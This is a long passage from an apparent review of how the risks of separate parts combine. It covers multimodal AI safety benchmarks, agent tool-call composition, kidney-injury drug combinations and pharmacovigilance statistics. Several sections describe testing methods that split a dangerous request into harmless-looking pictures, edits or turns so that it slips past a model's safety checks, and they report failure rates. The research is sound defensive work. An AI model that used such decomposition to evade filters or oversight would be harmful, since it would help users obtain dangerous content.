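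The leakage rates estimate the joint risk. No single table contains enough information to work out the secret, so the risk from any one agent is assumed to be zero and all of the leakage counts as interaction. Letting the questioner reach only one agent would test that assumption, since a lucky guess can also reveal a secret.

Patil and colleagues also gave the questioner a correct plan for the sequence of questions, to separate leakage from the difficulty of planning. The rates are therefore an upper bound on what the same questioner would achieve if it had to find the plan itself. A stronger model might still combine the answers better than Qwen3-32B did. The rates also don't measure how often anyone would try this.

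### One output judged alone and in context

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, come closer to scoring a generated part both alone and in combination. Their test set, Uni-SafeBench, contains 2,939 malicious requests, many of them for models that can both read and produce pictures. A judge model scores each output twice, once alone and once with a short summary of the request's purpose. An instruction to detach one wire inside a piece of equipment, for instance, looks harmless until the reader knows that the equipment runs at high voltage.

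The context mattered most for edited pictures. The judge marked 17.8% of them unsafe when given only the picture and 36.0% when also given the intent, so at least 18.2% must have passed alone and failed in context. For generated text, the two rates were almost the same, 20.6% and 21.7%, perhaps because harmful text usually makes its subject plain.

A larger judge model marked more edited pictures unsafe than the original judge did, both alone (26.1%) and in context (42.3%), so the gap does not depend on one judge. The figure for pictures alone is still less reliable, because the original judge agreed with human reviewers on about 80% of edited pictures seen alone, compared with 93% of those seen with the intent. The summary may also have pushed some verdicts towards "unsafe", because the model that wrote it had access to the request's category of harm.

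This design measures the risk of the output alone and the joint risk of the output with the request. Because the request is malicious and isn't part of the output, the study does not show two harmless parts of an output becoming dangerous together. The same method could test for this if a judge scored a generated paragraph alone, the picture beside it alone, and then both together.

### Harmless pictures with harmless questions

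The largest group of experiments varies the input. A tester chooses a picture and a question that are each harmless but dangerous together, gives them to a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, and checks the reply.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a set of 269 pairs of inputs meant to be harmless separately but unsafe together. When given the combined inputs, GPT-4V, the best of the 15 models tested at the time, replied safely in about 53% of cases, and 13 of the 15 were below 50%. As evidence that the separate parts are harmless, the commercial safety filters for GPT-4V and Gemini classed about 95% and 96% of the entries as safe, respectively.

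*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) widened the design to 4,031 picture-text pairs of five kinds. In three kinds, the picture, the text or both are unsafe. In the other two, both parts are safe, but the combination is dangerous in one kind and harmless in the other. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, gave harmful replies to 91.2% of the dangerous pairs with safe parts, compared with 71% to 79% of the pairs with an unsafe part. InternVL2.5-8B gave harmful replies to 86.8% and 48% to 62%, respectively. Both models therefore gave harmful replies most often when safe parts formed a dangerous combination, although each kind of pair uses different requests, which may account for some of the difference.

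*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of safety labels for parts and wholes. For each of 8,187 picture-text pairs, human annotators rated the picture alone, the text alone and both together as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classified the pairs correctly about 90% of the time when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when two safe parts made an unsafe pair. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both parts correctly, so it had failed only at combining them.

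VLSU also labels some combinations as less serious than one of their parts. For example, annotators may rate a pair as only borderline when it combines an unsafe picture of a historical event with an ordinary educational question. Models tended to overrate the severity of such pairs. A checker that judges a pair by its worst part would make the same mistake, so ignoring interactions can cause false alarms as well as missed dangers.

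These labels fill the three rows of the layout that contain at least one part, but they classify content rather than measure how often harm occurs. Treating them as risks of 0 or 1 can mislead. If two safe parts make an unsafe pair, the contrast is correctly 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If both parts and the pair are unsafe, the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. That looks like protection, but it arises only because a label cannot go above 1.

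The parts in these test sets are not always as neutral as their labels suggest. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six sets by testing how well a model could predict the safety label without seeing the picture. On HoliSafe, the best of 14 open models, given only the request, ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 91.4% of the time. Some HoliSafe requests are openly unsafe, which may explain part of this result, but a high score on such a set is weak evidence that a model combined the picture with the text.

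Another test set, MSSBench, pairs each request with both a safe and an unsafe scene, so the text alone can't distinguish the two cases. Image size often could, however. A rule that labeled every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right in 82.3% of cases, which matched or beat six of seven commercial models. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 88.4%. It scored 92.0% on a corrected version in which size no longer helps, so the low scores from 2024 do not describe the best current models.

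A model that can tell which of two scenes is more dangerous may still not mention the danger. Barrios and Barrios asked two small models for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once with a view from above a rail yard and once with a view from the track. When asked to classify the risk, both models rated the track scene as riskier. When asked only the original question, both explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track.

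### The same danger in a different form

Some experiments compare a request that uses a picture with a text-only version of the same request. The text-only version usually spells out what the picture showed, so both versions contain the whole danger. Both results are therefore joint risks, and the difference between them is the effect of the format rather than the effect of adding a second part.

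Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) reported an early experiment in *MSTS*, using models from August 2024. They wrote 400 requests that each paired text with a picture, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a picture of bleach, then rewrote each one as text that named the object. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe replies to 7.3% of the requests with pictures (about 29) and 2.5% of the text-only versions (10). GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the requests in both versions.

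Later comparisons mostly found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. In *CSR-Bench* (2026), eight of nine open models had lower safety scores with pictures than with text alone, by between 0.2 and 13.8 points, and the ninth improved by 4.7. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a much larger gap in a pilot test, where 98.3% of replies were safe when the text stated the hazard and 53.3% when only the picture showed it. They also examined 200 failures by one model, half of them from SIUO. In 37%, the reply ignored the risky object. In the other 63%, the reply addressed the object but missed why it mattered, so better visual perception alone would not have prevented most of the failures.

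A model can have a low joint risk because it failed to understand the combination. Röttger and colleagues counted replies as "safe by accident" when the model misunderstood the request or asked for needless clarification. These made up 54.0% of all replies from xGen-MM, an open model. Its joint risk could rise if it understood pictures better.

The same explanation may apply to the findings of *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that generate pictures as well as text. The researchers started from descriptions of unsafe results and turned each into several tasks with the same target, for a total of 6,802 scenarios. One task asks for the picture in a single text request. Others combine two harmless-looking pictures or reach the target through a series of harmless-looking edits. Five of the models could do all three kinds of task.

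| Model | Single text request | Combining two pictures | Series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 28.5% | 36.0% |

*Percentage of attempts that produced a harmful picture.*

Splitting the danger into harmless-looking parts raised GPT-5's rate in both tasks and Gemini's in one, but lowered the rate for the three open models. The open models may be worse at merging pictures and following a series of edits. If so, their apparent safety would disappear as they improved. Lee and colleagues expect such risks to grow as models get better at combining material. The table is consistent with that, but five models are too few to establish it.

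### What the choice of test cases hides

The researchers chose nearly all of these cases because the parts looked harmless and the whole did not. The experiments therefore show that dangerous interactions exist and that many models handled them badly, but they cannot show how common such interactions are in ordinary use.

SIUO shows how strong the selection can be. For the AI-assisted part of the set, the researchers sampled 2,000 pictures and had GPT-4o write questions meant to make each one dangerous, which produced 1,019 questions. A safety check on the text alone reduced these to 964, and human reviewers, who also considered difficulty, kept 102. That is about 5% of the pictures, but it doesn't estimate how often a person's question and picture form a dangerous pair, because GPT-4o was asked to produce one every time.

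A model's failure rate on the SIUO test set doesn't show how many unsafe replies it will give in ordinary use, because that also depends on how common such cases are. GPT-4V failed on about 47% of the SIUO cases it was tested on. Suppose it fails equally often on similar cases in ordinary use. It would then give about 4,700 unsafe replies per million picture questions if one question in 100 were of this kind, but about five if one in 100,000 were.

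Selecting parts because they passed a safety check can also make the interaction look larger than it is. In the SIUO text check, one model answered each question without the picture and another judged the answer. A question that gets an unsafe answer 20% of the time would pass a single check 80% of the time. Some questions that pass will therefore be risky on their own, and an analyst who assumes they carry no risk will attribute that risk to the combination. Retesting the selected parts with new answers would correct this.

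Filling in the missing rows of the layout also requires a suitable substitute for the absent part. Removing a picture can make "Should I drink all of this?" impossible to answer. Barrios and Barrios scored each case with the original picture, with a plain grey picture of the same size, and with no picture, which helps to separate the effect of the scene from the effect of having any picture at all. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) instead made 2,452 variants of 1,181 picture-and-text scenarios, each with a targeted change to the evidence that makes the scenario safe or unsafe. Because these variants keep the rest of the case fixed, they are a better basis for an interaction contrast than unrelated requests. However, the scenarios are constructed, so estimating how often dangerous pairs occur requires a sample of real user requests and model answers.

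## When does adding up the risks of the parts give the wrong total?

Anyone who has tested the parts of an output separately, but never together, has to estimate the joint risk. The simplest estimate comes from the *additive risk model*, which extends the additive rule from two components to any number. For k components, it predicts a joint risk of

r0 + (r1 − r0) + (r2 − r0) + … + (rk − r0)

where r0 is the risk with no component present and r1 to rk are the risks with one component each. With ten components, the model needs only 11 measured risks, whereas measuring every combination would take 1,024.

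The model is also nearly right when harms are rare and each part causes harm separately, because then hardly anyone is harmed by two parts at once.

### Harm that needs both parts

Suppose an AI agent makes two tool calls. One copies a file of customer records into an empty folder, and the other makes that folder public. The first call alone leaves the records private, and the second alone exposes only an empty folder. Together they make the records public. The additive model predicts a risk of zero, but the actual joint risk is 100%.

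*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) turns this pattern into a theorem. The proof treats capabilities as points and the rules for combining them as arrows. In an ordinary graph, each arrow runs from one capability to another and means that having the first is enough to obtain the second. In a *directed hypergraph*, an arrow can start from several capabilities, and it applies only if the system has all of them. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

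The proof needs only three points: u1 (copying the file), u2 (making the folder public) and the forbidden result f (exposed records). The single rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f.

1. A system with only u1 cannot apply the rule, because the rule also requires u2. Its closure is just u1, so it is safe.
2. A system with only u2 is safe for the same reason.
3. A system with both can apply the rule. Its closure contains f, so it is unsafe.

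Two safe sets of capabilities can therefore form an unsafe one, so passing a test on each component cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. An ordinary graph cannot represent this failure because each of its arrows starts from a single capability. In such a graph, the system can reach nothing with u1 and u2 together that it couldn't already reach from one of them. An engineer can add an artificial "has both" point to the graph, but only after realising that the combination matters.

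Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied the same pattern for decades. The theorem proves only that such systems can exist. To see how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which AI agents used several tools, and found at least one such requirement in 42.6% of them. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench, both public test sets.

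These requirements are a normal part of useful work. In Spera's example of booking a trip, the step that finds the best price needs the traveller's profile, the list of flights and the list of hotels. So the 42.6% is not a rate of harm, and Spera states that it does not show that any safety incident occurred. The figure is also provisional, because an automatic rule identified the requirements in ToolBench and Spera had not yet measured how often the rule was wrong. Tests on two more data sets were still pending.

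Later work shows that no list of approved agents can exactly identify which combinations are safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) imagine two kinds of agent, senders and receivers, each of which is safe alone. Sender 1 sends the number 1, and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1 and otherwise stops, while receiver 2 does the same for a 2.

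Now suppose someone wants a list such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are then both on the list, and they are a dangerous pair, so no such list can exist.

The proof depends on the word "exactly". A stricter list could exclude every agent that would run a dangerous program if it received some message. This would keep out the dangerous pairs in this example but also block harmless ones, such as sender 1 with receiver 2. Another option is to inspect the whole system. Franco and Gershenson point out that a group of agents seen all at once is one bigger agent. If its memory and messages are limited, an inspector can in principle determine whether it is safe, though this may take impractically long and requires access to every company's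 agents.

In one reported experiment, a combination of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models in isolation. Adding two 3% risks would predict at most 6%.

### Limits that only the total exceeds

Suppose an answer recommends a cold remedy and a painkiller that contain the same drug. In this invented example, the remedy supplies 6 units a day, the painkiller supplies 5, and any total above 10 causes harm. Each product alone has zero risk, but together they supply 11 units and are certain to cause harm, even though they don't react with each other as bleach and ammonia do. The additive model fails here because it adds the risks instead of adding the doses and comparing the total with the limit. The same mistake could let two shopping agents spend $60 and $50 from an account that holds $100.

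Real limits are rarely so sharp, but a gradual curve can have a similar effect. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva and colleagues (2002) tested eight weak estrogenic chemicals, which imitate the hormone estrogen, on yeast cells modified to respond to it. The dose of each chemical was too low to have an observable effect on its own, and below the level that would produce 1% of the full effect. The eight separate effects would therefore add up to less than 8% of the full effect. The mixture had a substantial effect, which both simple addition of effects and the independent-action rule clearly underestimated.

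Dose addition, also called concentration addition, predicted the result very well. It divides each chemical's dose by the dose at which that chemical alone would produce a chosen effect. If the fractions add up to 1, the mixture should produce that effect. Eight doses can each lie on the flat early part of the response curve while their total lies on the steep part.

Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, found the same thing in live fish. They exposed male fathead minnows to five estrogenic chemicals, each at one fifth of the concentration that produces half the maximum response. None of the five alone caused a statistically significant rise in vitellogenin, an egg-yolk protein that normally only females make. Under dose addition, the five one-fifth doses together should produce half the maximum response, and the results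 were consistent with that.

A part that passes a safety test may therefore have a small effect that the test could not detect, and several such parts may add up to a large one. Both experiments measured a biological response rather than injuries, so they provide little evidence about the size of any risk to people. They also relied on a common unit, which the parts of an AI answer sometimes share, such as milligrams of a drug, money spent or permissions granted. A common unit is much harder to identify for several mildly discouraging sentences addressed to someone who is depressed.

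### Totals above 100%

If three parts each have a 40% risk and the background risk is zero, the additive model gives a total risk of 120%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 78.4%. If one output can cause several separate harms, the sum of 1.2 is still meaningful as the average number of harms per output.

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of this kind. It presents a training method that protects chatbots against attacks spread over many turns, and it defines the risk of a conversation as the sum of the probabilities that each reply is unsafe, which equals the expected number of unsafe replies. It also gives a formula for the chance of at least one unsafe reply. If each turn carries a risk of at least p, given that no earlier reply was unsafe, that chance over T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. With a risk of exactly 1% per turn, the expected number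 and the chance of at least one are close in short conversations and diverge as the number of turns grows.

| Turns | Sum of the risks | Chance of at least one unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |
| 200 | 200% | 86.6% |

When harms are independent, adding up their risks overstates the total risk by at most half the square of the sum. A sum of 10% is therefore too high by at most 0.5 percentage points, and a sum of 1% by at most 0.005 percentage points.

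The 100% ceiling on risk can also hide an interaction. Suppose hostile test prompts produce harm 60% of the time with only the first component, 70% with only the second and 0% with neither. The additive prediction is 130%, so even a joint risk of 100% gives a contrast of −30 points. An analyst would have to call the pair sub-additive even if each component made the other more dangerous. This kind of interaction is easier to detect with prompts that cause harm less often.

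### Failures with a common cause

Suppose a model states the wrong dose of a medicine in 1% of its answers and leaves out an important warning in 1%. Suppose also that these failures harm a reader only if both occur in the same answer. If the failures are independent, both occur in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of answers.

If a tenth of each kind of failure has the same cause, such as the model mistaking a child's prescription for an adult's, that cause alone produces both failures in 0.1% of answers. The remaining failures, at 0.9% each, coincide by chance in another 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, nearly 11 times the figure for independent failures. The additive model predicts no harm, because neither failure is harmful alone.

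If either failure were enough to cause harm, the shared cause would lower the risk instead. Adding the two risks would give 2%, and the actual risk would be 1.99% if the failures were independent. The shared cause would lower it to 1.89% because more of the failures would occur in the same answers.

Shared causes are probably common in AI outputs, since one model often writes every part of an answer from the same prompt. If the same model also checks the answer, it may repeat its own misreading. Spera leaves this case as an open problem, because the probability of reaching a forbidden result is harder to calculate when several rules depend on the same earlier step. Counting how often the two failures occur together avoids assuming that they are independent.

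### Three parts with harmless pairs

The customer file in the earlier example might be encrypted, with a third tool call that decrypts it. Copying the encrypted file into a public folder would then reveal only scrambled data. Decrypting it in a private folder would reveal nothing to outsiders, and a public folder without the file is harmless. The records leak only if the agent makes all three calls, so testing every call alone and every pair would show no risk, and all the harm would appear in the three-way contrast.

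A well-known medical example is the "triple whammy", in which taking three kinds of drug together can injure the kidneys. The three are a diuretic, which makes the body lose water; an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen; and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, both of which lower blood pressure by acting on the same hormone system.

Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, explain how the harm could arise. The diuretic lowers blood volume, and the painkiller narrows the vessel that carries blood into the kidney's filter. The kidney can normally keep up the pressure in the filter by narrowing the vessel that leads out, but the third drug blocks this response.

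In a study of 487,372 people in the UK who took drugs for high blood pressure, 2,215 went to hospital with acute kidney injury. Adding a painkiller to only one of the other two kinds of drug did not raise the rate overall. Adding it to both raised the rate by 31% (95% confidence interval 12% to 53%), and by 82% in the first 30 days.

The study gives only weak evidence that the pairs are harmless, so it is not a clear case of harmless pairs and a harmful triple. In an accompanying editorial, *Safety of coprescribing NSAIDs with multiple antihypertensive agents*, Nitsch and Tomlinson (2013) pointed out that the confidence intervals for the pairs were wide. In the first 30 days, the estimated rate with the diuretic and painkiller together was 1.46 times the rate with the diuretic alone, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.24. Lapi and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a positive interaction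 between these two drugs, with a RERI of 0.38.

A more recent study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026), contradicts the usual account. It used insurance claims from 92,880 Japanese patients who had suffered at least one acute kidney injury. It compared periods with and without the drugs in the same person, which removes the effect of lasting differences between patients. The rate of injury during use of all three drugs was 1.01 times the rate during use of only the diuretic and the painkiller (interval 0.86 to 1.19). On this evidence, the dangerous combination is the diuretic and the painkiller, and the third drug adds little or no risk.

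The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the studies made different comparisons. Lapi and colleagues measured the effect of adding the painkiller for patients already on the other two drugs. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* made a similar comparison in Japan and found that the rate with the painkiller was 2.08 times the rate without it. Kunitsu and colleagues measured the effect of adding the third drug for patients already on the diuretic and the painkiller. If the diuretic and the painkiller are dangerous together, that could explain both findings. Testing whether there is also a three-way interaction would require comparable risk estimates for all eight combinations of the three drugs.

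Confounding is also a problem. Nitsch and Tomlinson note that patients who receive these combinations are usually already at high risk of kidney injury. Comparing patients with themselves does not fully solve this, because their health changes over time. Kunitsu and colleagues found a rate of kidney injury almost ten times as high during diuretic use as during periods without any of the drugs, but some of that increase may be because doctors prescribe diuretics when patients get worse. However, adjusting for hospital stays changed the results little.

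### Parts that make each other safer

Adding can also give too high a total. In an invented example, the background risk of injury is 0.1%, and an instruction for unblocking a drain raises it to 0.5% when it appears alone. A warning to wear gloves and goggles has no effect by itself, so the risk with the warning alone is also 0.1%. When the instruction and warning appear together, 0.2% of readers are injured. The additive model predicts 0.5%, so the contrast is −0.3 percentage points. If readers ignored the warning, the joint risk would stay at 0.5% and the contrast would be zero, so the presence of a warning does not establish that it works.

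The sum can also be wrong because parts repeat each other. If two sentences recommend the same dangerous step, each with a 1% risk, a reader who takes the step once faces a joint risk of about 1%, not the 2% that adding gives.

In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set is also safe, so removing a capability never creates danger. This is reasonable for many kinds of tool access, but the framework cannot represent a protective warning, because an instruction may be acceptable only when the warning accompanies it. A filter that deletes sentences one at a time, or a second agent that shortens the answer, could therefore make the answer more dangerous by removing the warning.

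A sub-additive result can also be misleading. When Kunitsu and colleagues counted only each patient's first kidney injury, the rate with all three drugs was 0.41 times the rate with just the diuretic and the painkiller. The third drug may protect some patients, but doctors may also have stopped prescribing it to patients whose kidneys were already getting worse.

### Why the union bound does not rule out dangerous combinations

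Super-additive risk seems to contradict a basic rule of probability, the *union bound*. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, even if the events share a cause. In the invented bathroom example, the risk was 0.3% with only the bleach recommendation and 0.2% with only the ammonia recommendation. The bound seems to limit the risk with both to 0.5%, but it was 2.0%.

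The bound is correct, but it applies only to the events in the sum, which here are the harm that would occur with the bleach recommendation alone and the harm that would occur with the ammonia recommendation alone. Harm that occurs only when a reader receives both is a third event, and testing each recommendation separately does not measure it. Its probability is at least 1.5%, as calculated earlier, and adding it to the sum gives a valid bound on the total risk.

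Judging each part in context can capture this missing harm. Li and colleagues judge each reply in light of the conversation so far. If a chatbot recommends bleach in its second reply and ammonia in its twelfth, the twelfth can count as unsafe even though it would pass alone. To limit the risk of a whole conversation, Li and colleagues work with tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. They assume that every unsafe reply contains at least one token that is unsafe given everything before it. This assumption could hold for a checker that evaluates the ammonia sentence with the bleach sentence as context, but not for one that evaluates each sentence separately.

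Risks measured on isolated prompts do not have this protection. Li and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training score on single prompts even though one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does.

### When adding is good enough

The additive model is a reasonable first approximation if the total risk is small, perhaps below 10%, and each part causes its harm separately, without drawing on a shared limit or changing how the reader uses another part. The analyst also needs to measure the separate risks on the same kind of users and requests, since otherwise the sum doesn't describe any real population.

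Toxicology offers some support for predicting a whole from its parts. In the late 1990s, according to Brian and colleagues, researchers reported spectacular synergies between pairs of estrogenic pesticides, then withdrew the results because of problems reproducing them. Dose addition has held up much better. *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays* (Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2012), which tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals, describes growing evidence that dose addition predicts the effects of estrogenic mixtures on cells well, although some studies found small deviations. But this research added doses rather than risks, and it used chemicals that act in similar ways, whereas the parts of an AI answer are often much less alike.

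An analyst who doubts the additive model can add a correction for each pair of components, equal to that pair's interaction contrast. For ten components, this requires measuring 56 risks: one for the background, ten for single components and 45 for pairs. The corrected model would predict the risk from combining the public folder with the unencrypted file, but it would still predict no risk from the three tool calls that expose the encrypted file.

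## How do drug safety agencies find harmful drug combinations in reports?

Drug safety agencies search for harmful drug combinations in databases of *spontaneous reports*, which describe suspected drug reactions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs another for the World Health Organization (WHO), with reports from many countries.

Each report describes an adverse event and lists one or more drugs, at least one of which the reporter marks as a suspect. Reporters can also mark drugs as having interacted, but they often list them as separate suspects or blame only one. *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007) therefore counts every report that lists the event and both drugs in a pair, whatever role the reporter gave each drug.

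### What the reports leave out

As the cerivastatin case showed, we can't calculate the four risks from reports alone, because we don't know how many people took each drug without harm. The usual substitute is the *reporting rate*, the share of a drug's reports that mention the event.

A reporting rate can differ greatly from the actual risk. By the end of 2004, 25% of the WHO reports that listed cerivastatin without gemfibrozil mentioned rhabdomyolysis. In the insurance-claims study described earlier, people taking cerivastatin alone had about 5 hospitalised cases of rhabdomyolysis per 10,000 person-years.

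The reporting rate also depends on the drug's other side effects. Suppose the same number of people take each of two drugs, and each drug leads to 10 reports of liver injury. The first has few other side effects and receives 100 reports in total, while the second also causes rashes and receives 1,000. The reporting rates for liver injury are then 10% and 1%, although the risk of liver injury may be the same.

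### Measures for one drug

For a single drug and event, analysts sort all the reports into a two-by-two table. These are the WHO counts for cerivastatin, calculated from the totals that Norén and colleagues give.

| | Rhabdomyolysis | Other events only |
|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin listed | a = 3,022 | b = 6,159 |
| Cerivastatin not listed | c = 3,299 | d ≈ 3,188,000 |

*Disproportionality analysis* asks whether a is larger than the rest of the table would predict. Three measures are common.

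The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the drug's reporting rate by the rate in all other reports: [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]. For cerivastatin, this is 32.9% divided by 0.103%, or about 318.

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. It is (a/b) / (c/d), or ad/bc, which comes to about 474. The two ratios are nearly equal when the event makes up a small share of the drug's reports, but they differ here because it makes up a third.

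The *information component* (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected reports, so each one-unit increase means that ratio doubles. If cerivastatin and rhabdomyolysis were unrelated, the database would contain about 9,181 × 6,321 / 3,200,000 = 18 reports with both. It contains 3,022, which gives an IC of 7.4. The IC is Bayesian because the calculation starts from the assumption that the drug and the event are unrelated, which pulls the result towards zero when there are few reports. A common version adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, which barely changes the result here.

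A typical rule for a signal requires at least three reports and a 95% interval entirely above 1 for the PRR or ROR, or above 0 for the IC. The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls a result that meets such a rule a "signal of disproportionate reporting", to distinguish it from a risk of harm.

None of these figures tells an agency whether gemfibrozil mattered. Of the 3,022 reports in the first cell, 1,084 listed gemfibrozil as well.

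### How many reports to expect for a pair

Norén and colleagues sort the same reports into four groups. Their reporting rates, f00 to f11, take the place of the four risks.

| Drugs listed | Reports | With rhabdomyolysis | Reporting rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 3,185,000 | 3,079 | f00 = 0.10% | 0.001 |
| Gemfibrozil only | 5,325 | 220 | f10 = 4.1% | 0.043 |
| Cerivastatin only | 7,750 | 1,938 | f01 = 25% | 0.333 |
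| Both | 1,431 | 1,084 | f11 = 76% | 3.12 |

They want to compare f11 with what it would be if the two drugs' excess risks added. Reporting rates can't be added directly, because a rate is a share of all reports and can't exceed 100%, but the odds can be added under one assumption.

1. Suppose that people taking a given set of drugs have a risk r of the event and a risk q of any other reportable event.
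2. If reporters send in the same fraction of both, the odds of the event among the reports are r/q.
3. If q is the same whichever of the two drugs people take, the odds in all four groups are the risks divided by the same number.
4. Excess risks that add therefore give excess odds that add.

Writing o for the odds f/(1 − f), the expected joint odds are o10 + o01 − o00. This is the additive rule from earlier, with odds in place of risks. For the two drugs it gives 0.043 + 0.333 − 0.001 = 0.376 (before rounding), and turning these odds back into a share gives 0.376 / 1.376 = 27%. The full formula for the expected rate is

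g11 = 1 − 1 / [max(o00, o10) + max(o00, o01) − o00 + 1]

The two "max" terms set a floor at the background rate. If a drug's reports mention the event less often than that, the formula treats the drug as having no effect. Without the floor, a chance shortage of event reports for one drug would lower the expected rate and could make a harmless pair look dangerous. However, the floor also means that the formula leaves out real protective effects.

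The expected count, E111, is g11 times the number of reports that list both drugs, n11, which gives 0.273 × 1,431 = 391. The observed count, n111, is 1,084, about 2.8 times the expected count.

The assumption in step 3 is the weakest. If two drugs together also cause many other reactions, q rises for the pair and the method understates the interaction. Norén and colleagues suggest then comparing the event with a narrower set of unrelated events, but choosing that set takes clinical judgement and is hard to automate.

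### Shrinkage and the lower limit

A ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when both numbers are tiny. A single report where 0.01 were expected is 100 times the prediction, yet it could easily be a coincidence. Norén and colleagues therefore add 0.5 to both counts before taking the logarithm:

Ω = log2[(n111 + 0.5) / (E111 + 0.5)]

For the single report, Ω is log2(1.5 / 0.51) = 1.6, which corresponds to about three times the expected number of reports instead of 100 times. For cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, Ω is 1.47, and adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts makes no visible difference.

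A pair counts as a signal if the lower end of the 95% interval for Ω, written Ω025, is above zero. Most later studies calculate it as

Ω025 = Ω − 1.96 / (ln 2 · √n111)

which gives 1.47 − 0.09 = 1.38 for the cerivastatin pair.

This short formula is an approximation for large counts. For small counts, Norén and colleagues used an exact limit from the gamma distribution. For pairs in their results with three joint reports and an Ω of 2.05, the exact Ω025 is 0.00, but the short formula gives 0.42. With three reports, the short formula raises a signal if fewer than about 0.63 were expected, while the exact limit raises one only if fewer than about 0.35 were expected. The short formula can also flag a pair with two reports, which the exact limit never does. Norén and colleagues chose 0.5 because it was just enough to keep groups of fewer than three reports from standing out in the WHO data. Analysts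 who use the short formula should therefore also require at least three reports, as some studies do.

### Tests on known interactions

Norén and colleagues tried Ω on five drug pairs and compared it with logistic regression, whose interaction term uses a multiplicative rule for odds.

| Drugs and event | Joint reports with the event | Observed rate | Expected rate | Ω | Ω025 | Logistic interaction (log2) |
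|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and oral contraceptives: delayed bleeding | 10 of 23 | 43% | 0.6% | 4.03 | 3.00 | infinite |
| Diuretics and anti-inflammatory painkillers: cardiac events | 25 of 278 | 9% | 3.9% | 1.16 | 0.54 | 1.23 |
| Terfenadine and ketoconazole: ventricular fibrillation | 5 of 27 | 19% | 1.0% | 2.86 | 1.33 | 4.50 |
| Digoxin and clarithromycin: raised drug level | 35 of 85 | 41% | 12% | 1.72 | 1.20 | −0.03 |
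| Gemfibrozil and cerivastatin: rhabdomyolysis | 1,084 of 1,431 | 76% | 27% | 1.47 | 1.38 | −2.24 |

Ω is clearly positive for all five, while logistic regression does not detect the last two. For cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, the multiplicative rule predicts that about 94% of the joint reports should mention rhabdomyolysis, so the actual 76% makes the combination look protective. The prediction is so high because rhabdomyolysis is rare in the background reports. Gemfibrozil alone multiplies the background odds by about 45 and cerivastatin alone by about 345, and the rule multiplies the two factors.

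Incomplete reports make this worse. If a reporter leaves gemfibrozil off a report, a case involving both drugs is counted under cerivastatin alone, which raises the prediction for the pair. This distorts both rules, but Norén and colleagues expect it to distort the multiplicative rule more when the background is very low.

The comparison is biased towards Ω, because Norén and colleagues picked the last two pairs after an earlier multiplicative measure had missed them. They also found that about 600 very similar reports on cerivastatin and gemfibrozil came from a law firm. The signal doesn't depend on those reports. Even if all 600 mentioned rhabdomyolysis and an analyst removed them, 58% of the remaining reports on both drugs would mention it, about twice the expected rate.

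Norén and colleagues then calculated Ω025 for every pair and event in the WHO database, which produced 14,927 signals. Some of the strongest were unrelated to any interaction. Ten of the top 20 came from one series of 25 reports of squinting in patients who had received the same five drugs, which form ten pairs. Another signal linked the painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram to "drug abuse". It came from dispensing errors in which patients received one drug instead of the other because the brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, are similar.

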